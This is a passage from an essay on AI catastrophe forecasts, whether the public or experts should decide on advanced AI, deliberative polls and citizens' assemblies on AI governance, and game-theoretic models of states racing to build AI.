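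The panel forecast the risk of catastrophe again between 19 May and 10 June 2026, and the results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so the forecasts are not estimates of extinction. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The label "slow" may be misleading. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario in an earlier round described something close to AGI. If the later round kept that description, the 2% does not apply to a world in which AI stalls.

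In the panel's comparison, the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters gave 70%. These forecasts do not support the idea that ordinary people panic.

### The experts' record

The gap between 2% and 10% depends on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, published in 2026, concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

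This is thin evidence, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the article. The test had 15 problems. When the panel made its predictions, four models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 later solved five. Going from a combined three to five is less impressive than going from one model's 7% to another's 33%. But the panel was predicting the score of the best single model, and its predictions were still far off.

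In September 2025 the institute reported that specialists and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, whereas the median specialist in the 2022 tournament had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a similar case. The panel predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model measured by the research organization METR was at 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median member of the public predicted 3. On 8 May,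 before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With seven months of the year left, that result was already above the public's median forecast and only 0.3 hours below the experts'.

If experts keep underestimating the speed of progress, they probably give too little weight to the rapid scenario and so underestimate the overall risk. This inference is reasonable but not secure. The institute found no clear relationship between the tournament forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected. A good record on benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose extinction estimates deserve trust, and nobody can have a record of forecasting extinction itself.

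Specialists clearly know far more than the public about how AI systems work and what they can do, but their estimates of the probability that matters most for the decision differ by orders of magnitude. The premise that the public lacks expertise is largely correct, but the unstated premise that experts have the missing knowledge is only partly correct.

### How much risk, and for what

Even if experts agreed that a project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, people would still have to decide whether to accept that chance. Their decision would depend on what they hope to gain and how much they mind the danger.

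Aaronson's Faust parameter is an answer to this second question. He proposed it in a 2023 blog post, while on leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. His 2% was the most risk he might accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers.

Aaronson is a distinguished theorist of computation, so his opinion on what computers will be able to do deserves more weight than a bus driver's. But his 2% figure deserves no more weight than hers, because it reflects how much he wants those answers compared with how much he would mind the end of humanity. The bus driver could learn everything Aaronson knows about computers and still set her own figure at zero without being mistaken. She might set it higher if the benefit were a cure for her daughter's illness.

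Experts and the public can also differ about the benefits of AI for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In the spring 2026 round of the panel, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years. Experts may understand the benefits better, but they are also more likely to work in jobs that AI makes more valuable.

### Whether knowledge gives a right to decide

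Some political theorists think voters' ignorance is a reason to give them less power. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan compared how 1,510 ordinary Americans and 250 economists answered the same questions about the economy. He found that voters' mistakes tend to go in the same direction, such as underestimating the benefits of trade with foreigners. This contradicts the argument, long made by optimists about democracy, that random mistakes cancel out and leave the informed minority to decide the result. After adjusting for income, ideology and other differences, he estimated that most of the gap between the two groups came from the economists' greater knowledge. He thinks voters indulge their errors because a single vote almost never changes the outcome, and he saw some merit in giving extra votes to people who know more economics.

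Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right not to be subject to high-stakes political decisions made by an incompetent body, just as a defendant has a right to a jury that pays attention to the evidence. He defends epistocracy, or rule by those who know more, and discusses exams for voters, extra votes for the better informed and an expert council that could strike down laws.

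Neither argument applies well to AI. Caplan can estimate what informed voters would think about tariffs because economists largely agree about them. But an informed public would not know whether to adopt the specialists' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. Brennan's principle, if it covers private companies, also applies to the people now making the decision. A laboratory that cannot estimate within a factor of ten how likely its product is to kill everyone is not obviously a competent body. Brennan would need to show that it judges the question better than voters do.

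David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", grants in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people would rule more wisely than others, but he argues that being right about what others should do doesn't give a person authority to command them. In his view, authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably dispute any claim about who is wise. Educated people may also share unidentified biases that could do more harm than their education does good.

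In the Wisconsin survey, support for industry funding of AI research rises from 39% among people with a high-school education or less to 61% among graduates, and from 46% in households earning under $35,000 to 68% in those earning $200,000 or more. An electorate chosen for its education would be richer and more favourable to AI, and it would be hard to tell how much of the difference came from knowledge.

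Estlund thinks competence matters. He wants a procedure that reasonable people can accept and that tends to do better than choosing at random. A public confused enough to do worse than chance would be a problem for his theory too, and that is conceivable on some questions about AI.

A majority's authority also has limits unrelated to its competence. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a product that a quarter of people like and half hate, and says it would be wrong to ban it for that reason. He notes that more Americans have a favourable opinion of Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, than an unfavourable one, perhaps because some confuse him with Thomas Jefferson, and he is glad that chatbots don't defer to that opinion. But he thinks people should have a say over extreme risks from AI, just as they should over whether their neighbours own nuclear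 weapons, and that they may demand interventions against those risks that he would not normally consider.

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano answers with a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of society, and legislators, officials and scientists work out how to achieve them. Samuel replies to the charge of public ignorance in the same way. For AI, citizens would decide how much risk to accept and for which benefits, and experts would estimate the risk of each project and find ways to reduce it. Citizens also need a way to check that the experts are pursuing the aims citizens chose. Christiano suggests that rival experts can expose one another, and that people who understand part of a specialty can explain it to those who understand less. Americans seem comfortable with such a mixture. Eom and colleagues asked them to divide future debate on AI policy between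 science and the public's values, and on average they gave science 57% and values 42%.

Hélène Landemore goes further in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that large and diverse groups can be wiser than small groups of experts. Part of her case rests on the fact that the squared error of a group's average guess always equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. Suppose the true probability of an event is 10%, and three people guess 1%, 5% and 18%. Their average is 8%, so the group's squared error is 4. The members' squared errors average about 57, and the variance of their guesses is about 53. The group does much better than its typical member because the members err in different directions.

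The identity helps much less when people err in the same direction, as Caplan says voters do and as the forecasters who all expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Landemore also uses a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers beats a group of the individually best ones, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that the theorem is trivial and has little bearing on real groups. It also assumes that everyone can recognize a better solution once someone finds it. That may be true when a group looks for a loophole in a safety rule, but not when it estimates the probability of extinction, since nobody can look at 0.4% and 3% and see which is closer to the truth.

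### When the probability itself is in dispute

The objector's best reply to Christiano is that nobody can separate ends from means while the experts disagree this much. Suppose voters adopt Aaronson's figure and forbid any project with more than a 2% chance of causing extinction. They would allow AI development if they used the superforecasters' median estimate and forbid it if they used the specialists'. The simple average of the two is 1.7%, but a weighted average exceeds 2% if the specialists receive more than about 62% of the weight, so whoever sets the weights decides the outcome. Voters cannot derive the weights from their values, and the experts cannot set them impartially because the dispute is about which of them to believe.

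Values can also affect who becomes an expert. Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticized the study of human extinction in *Democratising Risk* while they were researchers at its main centres in Oxford and Cambridge. Most of the field works in those two cities or around San Francisco, and billionaires provide much of its funding. Its most influential approach combines the belief that humans should use technology to become something better with the view that we should maximize total well-being across the whole future. Both are minority positions. The second is a form of consequentialism, and less than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured any form of it. Landemore defines an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce, and Cremer and Kemp conclude that the field fits this definition.

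Cremer and Kemp accept that unrepresentative people can be right, but they worry that values enter the estimates through the definitions. Under the standard definition of existential risk, introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology counts as a catastrophe, because humanity never reaches its full potential. Journalists often misreport Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp also note that Ord considers AI the largest risk of the century, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe over delaying or stopping it. They suspect that hopes for what AI will bring partly explain this advice.

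Including more kinds of people among the experts is difficult. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes the outside ethics board that Google set up after two years of preparation. It had nine members, including the conservative president of the Heritage Foundation. Activists objected to her remarks about gay and transgender people, members resigned, and the board fell apart within a week.

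Better definitions would remove some of the difficulty. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from which futures are good, and they expect almost everyone to agree that extinction is bad. Christiano's division is much easier to apply to a question about whether everyone will die than to one about lost potential. But the 2022 tournament used the narrow question, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and its two groups still differed by a factor of eight, mostly because of the lack of data.

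Voters can still decide how to act when experts disagree. They could require a project's risk to stay below 2% on the more worried group's estimate, which would have stopped AI development in 2022. The objector can reply that some forecaster will always be worried enough to forbid anything, and the tournament's estimates, some of them above 37%, support this. A workable rule would have to specify a panel and a cut-off, such as the median or the 75th percentile of its estimates. Voters can choose the cut-off by deciding how cautious to be, without understanding neural networks.

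Choosing the panel is harder because voters have to judge whom to trust, and their ignorance may do the most harm here. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, people who scored high on its test most often named international scientific organizations, while those who scored low most often named the technology companies developing it.

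## Deliberation experiments: what people decide after being informed

To test whether ordinary people can learn enough to decide, researchers can teach a random sample of them and then ask for a decision. The political scientist James Fishkin began doing this in the 1980s with a method he called deliberative polling. A polling firm first questions a sample that mirrors the population. The organisers then hand out briefing papers with the arguments on each side, which outside advisers have checked for balance. Participants discuss the issues in small groups and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants fill in the original questionnaire again. Some organisers also survey a control group that takes no part, to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the month's news.

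*DeliberationBench* (2026) summarizes research finding that participants' average opinions often shift in these polls and that participants learn a measurable amount. People with opposing views can also move considerably closer together on complicated policy questions, though less so on issues that people mainly use to express their identity. AI risk seems to belong to the first group for now, since both Susan Rice and Steve Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

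A citizens' assembly also draws its members by lot, but is usually smaller and lasts longer. The members meet over several weekends, hear witnesses, write recommendations and vote on them. The result is a text that the members have agreed on, whereas a deliberative poll produces a set of private opinions. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports that organisers have run over 1,000 assemblies and similar panels worldwide, but acknowledges that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

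### A vote on two nuclear reactors

The closest precedent for a public decision about whether to build something dangerous comes from South Korea. Moon Jae-in had promised during his presidential campaign to cancel two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In 2017 his government put the question to a deliberative poll and committed to respecting the result. In the final count, 59.5% of the 471 participants wanted to resume construction, and the government did so.

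The discussions changed the balance between the two camps only slightly. Among participants who took a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the materials and 59.2% after a three-day session, according to *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026). The undecided share of the panel changed much more, falling from about 36% to about 3%. A small majority of the panel also favoured relying less on nuclear power in the long run, so the participants had not simply adopted the industry's position.

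This is good evidence against the claim that lay people cannot decide about a hazardous technology when experts disagree. The citizens understood the choice well enough to judge two half-finished reactors separately from energy policy as a whole, and the government accepted their decision even though it had wanted the opposite one. But reactors have decades of accident statistics, and even a very bad accident would leave most of the country alive. The government could also enforce the decision, because a state-controlled company was building the reactors.

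### Meta's Community Forums

The largest deliberative polls about digital technology have been Meta's. In November 2022 the company announced a series of Community Forums, which it described as a tool to help it make decisions about its products. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, ran the first one the following month. It asked how far owners of virtual-reality platforms are responsible for protecting users from bullying and harassment. Meta gives the sample as 6,488 people in 32 countries, while the lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll* reports more than 6,300 deliberators. The lab's *Metaverse Community Forum* concludes that global deliberation is "entirely feasible".

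The second forum, on chatbots, took place on the last weekend of October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the rest as a control group. Of those invited, 1,545 deliberated, about 9% of the people YouGov had interviewed. They talked by video on a platform that managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet participants and intervened when someone was rude, so the small groups needed no human moderators.

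The share of participants who thought AI's impact was positive rose by four to nine points in each country, reaching 54% in the United States and 82% in Brazil. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. Together, these increases suggest that participants were learning and not just absorbing the organisers' enthusiasm. But the share who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys, so some of the more favourable opinions may have come from using chatbots.

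Chang and colleagues' claim that the participants were highly representative, and that the results generalize to each country's population, seems too strong. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up to answer surveys, and only some of them wanted to spend a weekend talking about chatbots. Of the German participants, 65% held the Abitur, the school certificate that gives access to university, compared with somewhat over a third of German adults. To correct for this, the analysts gave the less educated participants' answers more weight in the totals, but this didn't change who was in the small groups, where participants influenced one another.

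None of the forum's questions was about whether to develop more powerful AI. The 38 proposals, under twelve headings, covered issues such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, whether it may discuss offensive topics, and whether people should be able to use one for romantic relationships. Meta also chose the four countries, each of which has many Meta users.

Participants in a third forum, in October 2024, discussed how AI agents should treat their users, for example how proactive and humanlike they should be. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports nearly 900 deliberators in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. However, Landemore wrote in Noema that both forums on generative AI, including this one, gathered more than 1,000 participants.

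Meta has not promised to follow any of the results of its community forums on AI. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, a post she wrote as the company's governance director, describes the aim as publishing what participants thought and generating feedback. In August 2025 Reuters reported that internal Meta guidelines had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passages. Alice Siu, the associate director of the Stanford lab, had spent years organising the forums. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), she responded that small groups still frequently set the rules for AI behind closed doors.

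### Public input at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for Claude, the list of principles Anthropic uses to train the model. Participants proposed short statements online and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the popular statements into principles, trained a model on them and compared it with a model trained on its own list. Anthropic estimated that the two lists shared about half of their ideas. The model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some tests.

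Landemore treats this as proof that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. There is some evidence of improvement, but it comes from one small experiment with tests that the company chose. The exercise was also not a deliberation in Fishkin's sense, because participants voted on statements without a briefing, experts to question or discussion with one another. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, written by a small internal team with input from some outside experts and the model itself, but without a public vote.

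OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave grants to ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public on the rules AI systems should follow. When it launched the programme in 2023, OpenAI said the experiments would not bind its decisions for the time being. Landemore, who advised the programme, wrote that it never came close to what the company's reach could support.

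The journalist Garrison Lovely is harsher in a November 2026 post in his newsletter Obsolete. He writes that the companies alone decide whether and how to use such input, which makes it little more than "market research". He complains that they ask people how they would adjust a machine designed to replace them, but never whether it should exist. "Market research" describes the companies' power over the results better than it describes their methods. Firms doing market research don't usually let an outside committee vet the materials, and they rarely publish the results. But a company can set aside a well-designed poll as easily as a poor one, and Anthropic's new constitution shows how little the earlier exercise constrained it.

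Lovely also asserts that, given the chance, the public would never choose to build such a machine. Polls of Americans partly support him, since few respondents want unregulated development. No deliberative experiment has tested his claim. Meta's participants became more positive about AI after a weekend of discussion, but they were thinking about chatbots, not superintelligence, so their shift does not refute him.

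Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, acknowledge that public input has improved some AI systems, but they do not count input as control. As evidence that investors' money sets the agenda, they cite the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, when the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. Besides public oversight, they want a publicly funded AI programme that works purely in the public interest. Such a programme would remove investors from the decision, but it would still need what they call a greenlight, because a government laboratory can also build AGI without asking anybody.

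According to the theory behind the forums, as described in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, people affected by a policy should have a right to communicate about its contents and to understand the reasons for it. These rights do not include a right to refuse the policy, which consent requires.

### Assemblies outside the companies

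Public bodies have started to consult people about AI too. In November 2025 the University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. The residents wrote 20 proposals, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* lists their main concerns as privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The organisers intend the proposals as a "compass" for policymakers, who don't have to follow them.

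The European Commission convened about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states for a panel on democratic resilience, with AI as one of several topics. The panel met three times over three months and produced 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the recommendations will "inform" the Commission's work, which is a weak commitment.

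Nobody has yet held a global assembly on AI. In July 2026, a group of organisations including Connected by Data launched a Citizens' Track on AI in Geneva, to coincide with the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance (Connected by Data, 2026). Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, asks officials to create "docking points" where international negotiators would have to consider the results of public deliberations. Negotiators have not agreed to any, and in September the organisers were still designing the community assemblies that would supply the results.

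### Drawing lots from the whole world

The 2021 Global Assembly on climate change is the best test of whether organisers can choose people by lot from all of humanity. Its organisers picked 100 points on the Earth's surface at random, weighted by population. Local organisations near each point recruited several candidates, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population by sex, age, education and views on climate change. The local organisations provided internet access and interpreters. The members deliberated online for almost 70 hours and presented a declaration at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow.

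Selection by lot therefore works worldwide, even for people who are poor, offline or unable to read a briefing in English. Supporters of the impossibility objection might otherwise assume that the practical obstacles can't be overcome.

The Global Assembly's 100 members were a very small sample, however. Each member stood for about 79 million people, and a country the size of Denmark had about a one in thirteen chance of having a member. A minority that makes up 1% of humanity would be missing from 37% of randomly drawn assemblies of that size (0.99<sup>100</sup>). If 100 random people split evenly on a question, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a 55 to 45 vote would tell us little about which side the rest of the world would favour. Meta's first forum had 65 times as many people and a margin of little more than one point, but it recruited survey volunteers with internet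 access. A lottery like the Global Assembly's with several thousand members could fix this, and it would be costly but not obviously impossible.

No government had promised to act on the Global Assembly's declaration. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe had official backing, but some of its proposals still met resistance from governments. Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang recommended the conference as a model for a global AI assembly in Fortune (2023), citing its four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens, its multilingual website with 5 million visitors and its 700,000 event participants. When the conference ended in May 2022, thirteen member governments declared that they opposed any hasty move towards the treaty changes that some of its proposals required.

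### The question nobody has asked

Participants in these exercises were never asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, how much risk of extinction would be acceptable, or whether companies should pause. No company or government had to follow the results on AI. The experiments therefore provide indirect evidence about the claim that publics cannot judge, and no evidence about what an informed public would decide.

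Researchers have made one small attempt to measure how people react to arguments about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, before and after Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience had chosen to come, and the main speaker was an advocate for one side, although a moderator did question him. Any change in their views would show how persuasive Soares is with people who attend science talks at Harvard, not what a random sample would think after also hearing his critics.

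A proper test looks feasible. The Korean procedure could be applied almost unchanged to a choice between continuing, pausing and prohibiting the development of superintelligence, and participants could also name their Faust parameters before and after deliberating. The briefing would be the difficult part, because specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of eight, whereas the organisers of a climate assembly can rely on reports that governments and scientists have already approved. A fair briefing would have to present both estimates and explain why they differ.

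Deliberation would not settle that disagreement. The tournament's forecasters failed to settle it in four months, and citizens will not do better in a weekend. Citizens don't need to settle it if their task is to decide how cautious to be when the experts disagree. The Korean panel did something similar, though with a much smaller range of possible outcomes. Until somebody runs the experiment, we can't know whether people would reach stable and consistent answers about a risk of this size, or whether their answers would change with the wording, as the AI researchers' answers did when AI Impacts asked them about dates.

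Even a perfect experiment would leave everyone who did not take part as uninformed as before. Fishkin's answer is that the participants show what the rest of us would think under the same conditions. This resembles the hypothetical agreement of the social contract philosophers, except that real people do the deciding and can surprise the person who set the question. But the people who did not take part have still not agreed, and they may disagree. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia voted almost unanimously for a new electoral system. In a referendum the next year, 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% that the government required, and in a second referendum in 2009 support fell to 39%.

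Ireland had more success combining a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalizing abortion, with 64% in favour of allowing it without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly had no power to change the law, but it prepared the question on which voters decided. In France, the citizens' climate convention of 2019 and 2020 had only President Emmanuel Macron's promise to pass on its proposals "without filter". He then rejected three of them and weakened others. It seems that a deliberation about AI would have force if someone with legal power committed to its result beforehand, or if a referendum followed.

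Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a way to give a panel some power over American companies without legislating for them directly. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from a pool submitted by laboratories, researchers and public petitions. Federal agencies would buy only models that follow one of the three. A company that refused would lose its government contracts. This would bind companies more than any exercise so far, but citizens would again choose only how a model behaves, and the company would still decide whether to build it. A developer that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars might also give up the contracts.

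### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore sets out the most ambitious plan in an August 2026 essay in Noema. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly, but she doubts there is time. So she proposes starting with the fastest method and correcting it with slower ones.

In the first tier, companies would use their chatbots to interview hundreds of millions of people about what AI should do for them, what it must never do and who should govern it. Within months, their models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution that keeps regional differences visible. Landemore notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and that Anthropic has interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. In the second tier, people would discuss and revise the draft together in a live online deliberation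 with AI facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace everything before it. She wants the United Nations to convene the global assembly so that the companies do not control the process.

She raises several objections herself, including that the first tier would draw on a huge but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity, which would limit its legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without declaring them void. This defence works for a document on how chatbots should behave, but it works badly for permission to build something that might kill everyone, because the excluded people may not survive to correct it.

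In Meta's 2023 forum, people who had never used a chatbot were generally more cautious about the proposals than users were. A consultation that companies ran through their own chatbots would leave out most non-users, so it would probably overstate how willing people around the world are to take risks.

Landemore also worries about the models that would write the summary. The Economist compared 25 of them with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries, and found that their values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She fears that such models would replace humanity's range of opinions with those of a small part of it. Outsiders also couldn't easily see how a model turned millions of answers into a text. Several models debating one another might leave a record of the positions they considered and dropped,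 but a few laboratories would still control all of them. The final document would have no more legal force than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, though she thinks such a document can still gain weight over decades. The decision to build superintelligence will come much sooner than that if the AI companies' forecasts are right.

Other researchers want to let AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) reports on a public platform where agents do this, and describes scaling deliberation without losing its virtues as an open problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* simulated the Korean reactor poll with agents built from the records of real survey respondents, which debated in groups of six. Initial support for resuming construction ranged from 29% to 70% across the simulated panels, compared with 57% in the real one. After three rounds, every simulated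 panel had a majority for halting the reactors, which the real citizens voted to finish. Agents that debated did not consistently come closer to the real panel than agents that reasoned alone.

This result does not count against Landemore's second and third tiers, in which humans do the deliberating. But even in those tiers, officials would have to check what the AI facilitators were doing. Weinberg (2026) concludes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

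### Whether there is time

In a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but said that he would not do this now "because the legislative process is so slow". He was discussing input to that document, not whether the public should decide if powerful AI is built, although he added that the same slowness was a reason to be careful about AI regulation. Lovely, who quotes the remark, notes that Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027 and expects joint oversight by governments to take years. On that schedule, the public would be consulted after the most important decision, whether to build powerful AI, had been made.

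The experiments did not depend on legislatures, which are slow. Meta's second forum took one weekend and the European panel took three months, not counting preparation. Even with preparation, a company with time to write a constitution also has time to put it to a random sample of citizens.

Some decisions will be too urgent for any panel. For these, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes convening an assembly in advance to set the limits within which officials may act in an emergency. An assembly could set limits for AI companies in the same way. It might decide that a model with certain dangerous abilities must not be trained further, and a regulator could then apply the rule within hours of a test result. Members would have to foresee which abilities will matter, and the forecasters' record suggests that the list would need regular revision.

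*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) comes closest to the question that the experiments left out. Landemore and Tang propose a worldwide citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Amodei and Altman had just promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to their systems. Landemore and Tang reply that evaluators who work for the laboratories, and who judge them by the laboratories' own thresholds, will not reassure a rival government. They hope that people from every part of the world would be more credible witnesses. However, their assembly could not force anyone to slow down, and they recognize that Washington and Beijing each fear that slowing first would give the other an advantage.

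## Formal models: when states in an AI race can agree to hold back

Landemore and Tang's assembly could ask Washington and Beijing to slow down, but each government would still have to guess what the other would do. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called any arms control around superintelligence "extremely unstable", because a state that fell months behind might never catch up. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes and disputes this passage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show under what assumptions his claim about incentives holds, though not what the two governments will do.

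### Two games

Suppose two states each decide whether to hold back or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its own. In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each state does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, since neither state gains by changing course alone, and a state races only because it expects the other to.

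The same situation can be either game, depending on the risk of catastrophe. If both states hold back, each gets 0. If one races alone and there is no catastrophe, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both race and there is no catastrophe, each gains 0.3. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 20, whoever causes it.

If the risk of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 15% with two, a lone racer expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, which is worse than the 0 it gets by holding back. Against a rival who races, a state expects −2.9 if it holds back and −2.745 if it races too, so racing is slightly better. Each state does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game. If the risks are instead 2% and 3%, a lone racer expects +0.58, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives one state's expected result for each combination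 of choices.

| Risk with one racer / two | Both hold back | It races alone | Rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 15% | 0 | −1.1 | −2.9 | −2.745 |
| 5% / 7.5% | 0 | −0.05 | −1.95 | −1.22 |
| 2% / 3% | 0 | +0.58 | −1.38 | −0.309 |

The game changes type at the risk level where racing alone stops being worthwhile, which here is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In general the threshold is W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D the loss from a catastrophe. The forum post derives the same formula. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The post disputes the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be true only if a catastrophe were no worse than victory is good.

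The formula leaves out the loss from being beaten because a state that expects its rival to comply is choosing between racing alone and holding back together, and it isn't beaten in either case. Fear of defeat can still undermine an agreement by making a state less willing to risk relying on its rival to comply, but it does not turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether an agreement is possible therefore depends on how large each government believes the risk to be. The 2022 tournament's median estimates, 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, covered the whole century, so they are only a rough guide to the risk from a race. But if extinction is 100 times as bad as winning is good, a government that believed the specialists would not want to race alone, while one that believed the superforecasters would. If the two governments split this way, no agreement would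 hold, because the less worried one would race whatever the other did.

The value of winning is also uncertain. A reader of the post commented that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The author replied that most people in government don't take life extension into account. Neither offered evidence, but a leader who did think this way would have a personal reason to race.

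### How much trust is enough

In an assurance game, both states do best if both hold back, but they may not reach that outcome. Let h be the probability a state assigns to its rival holding back. In the 10% case, racing leaves the state 1.1 worse off if the rival holds back and 0.155 better off if the rival races. Holding back has the higher expected payoff when 1.1h > 0.155(1 − h), or when h is above about 12%. A state could therefore be fairly sure that its rival was cheating and still do better by holding back.

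In the 5% case, a state loses only 0.05 by racing alone, while joining a rival's race saves it about 0.73. It therefore needs to be 94% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. This is still an assurance game, and a treaty would be stable in principle, but ordinary suspicion would be enough to destroy it. Close to the threshold, keeping the agreement depends mostly on verification, the parties' means of checking on each other.

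At the other extreme, states can hold back without trusting each other. If a second racer raised the risk from 10% to 16% instead of 15%, holding back would be the better choice even if the other state raced. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) criticizes people for treating all coordination as a prisoner's dilemma that only strong treaties or unusual virtue could solve. She notes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Her comparison applies to AI only if governments come to see racing as clearly bad for themselves.

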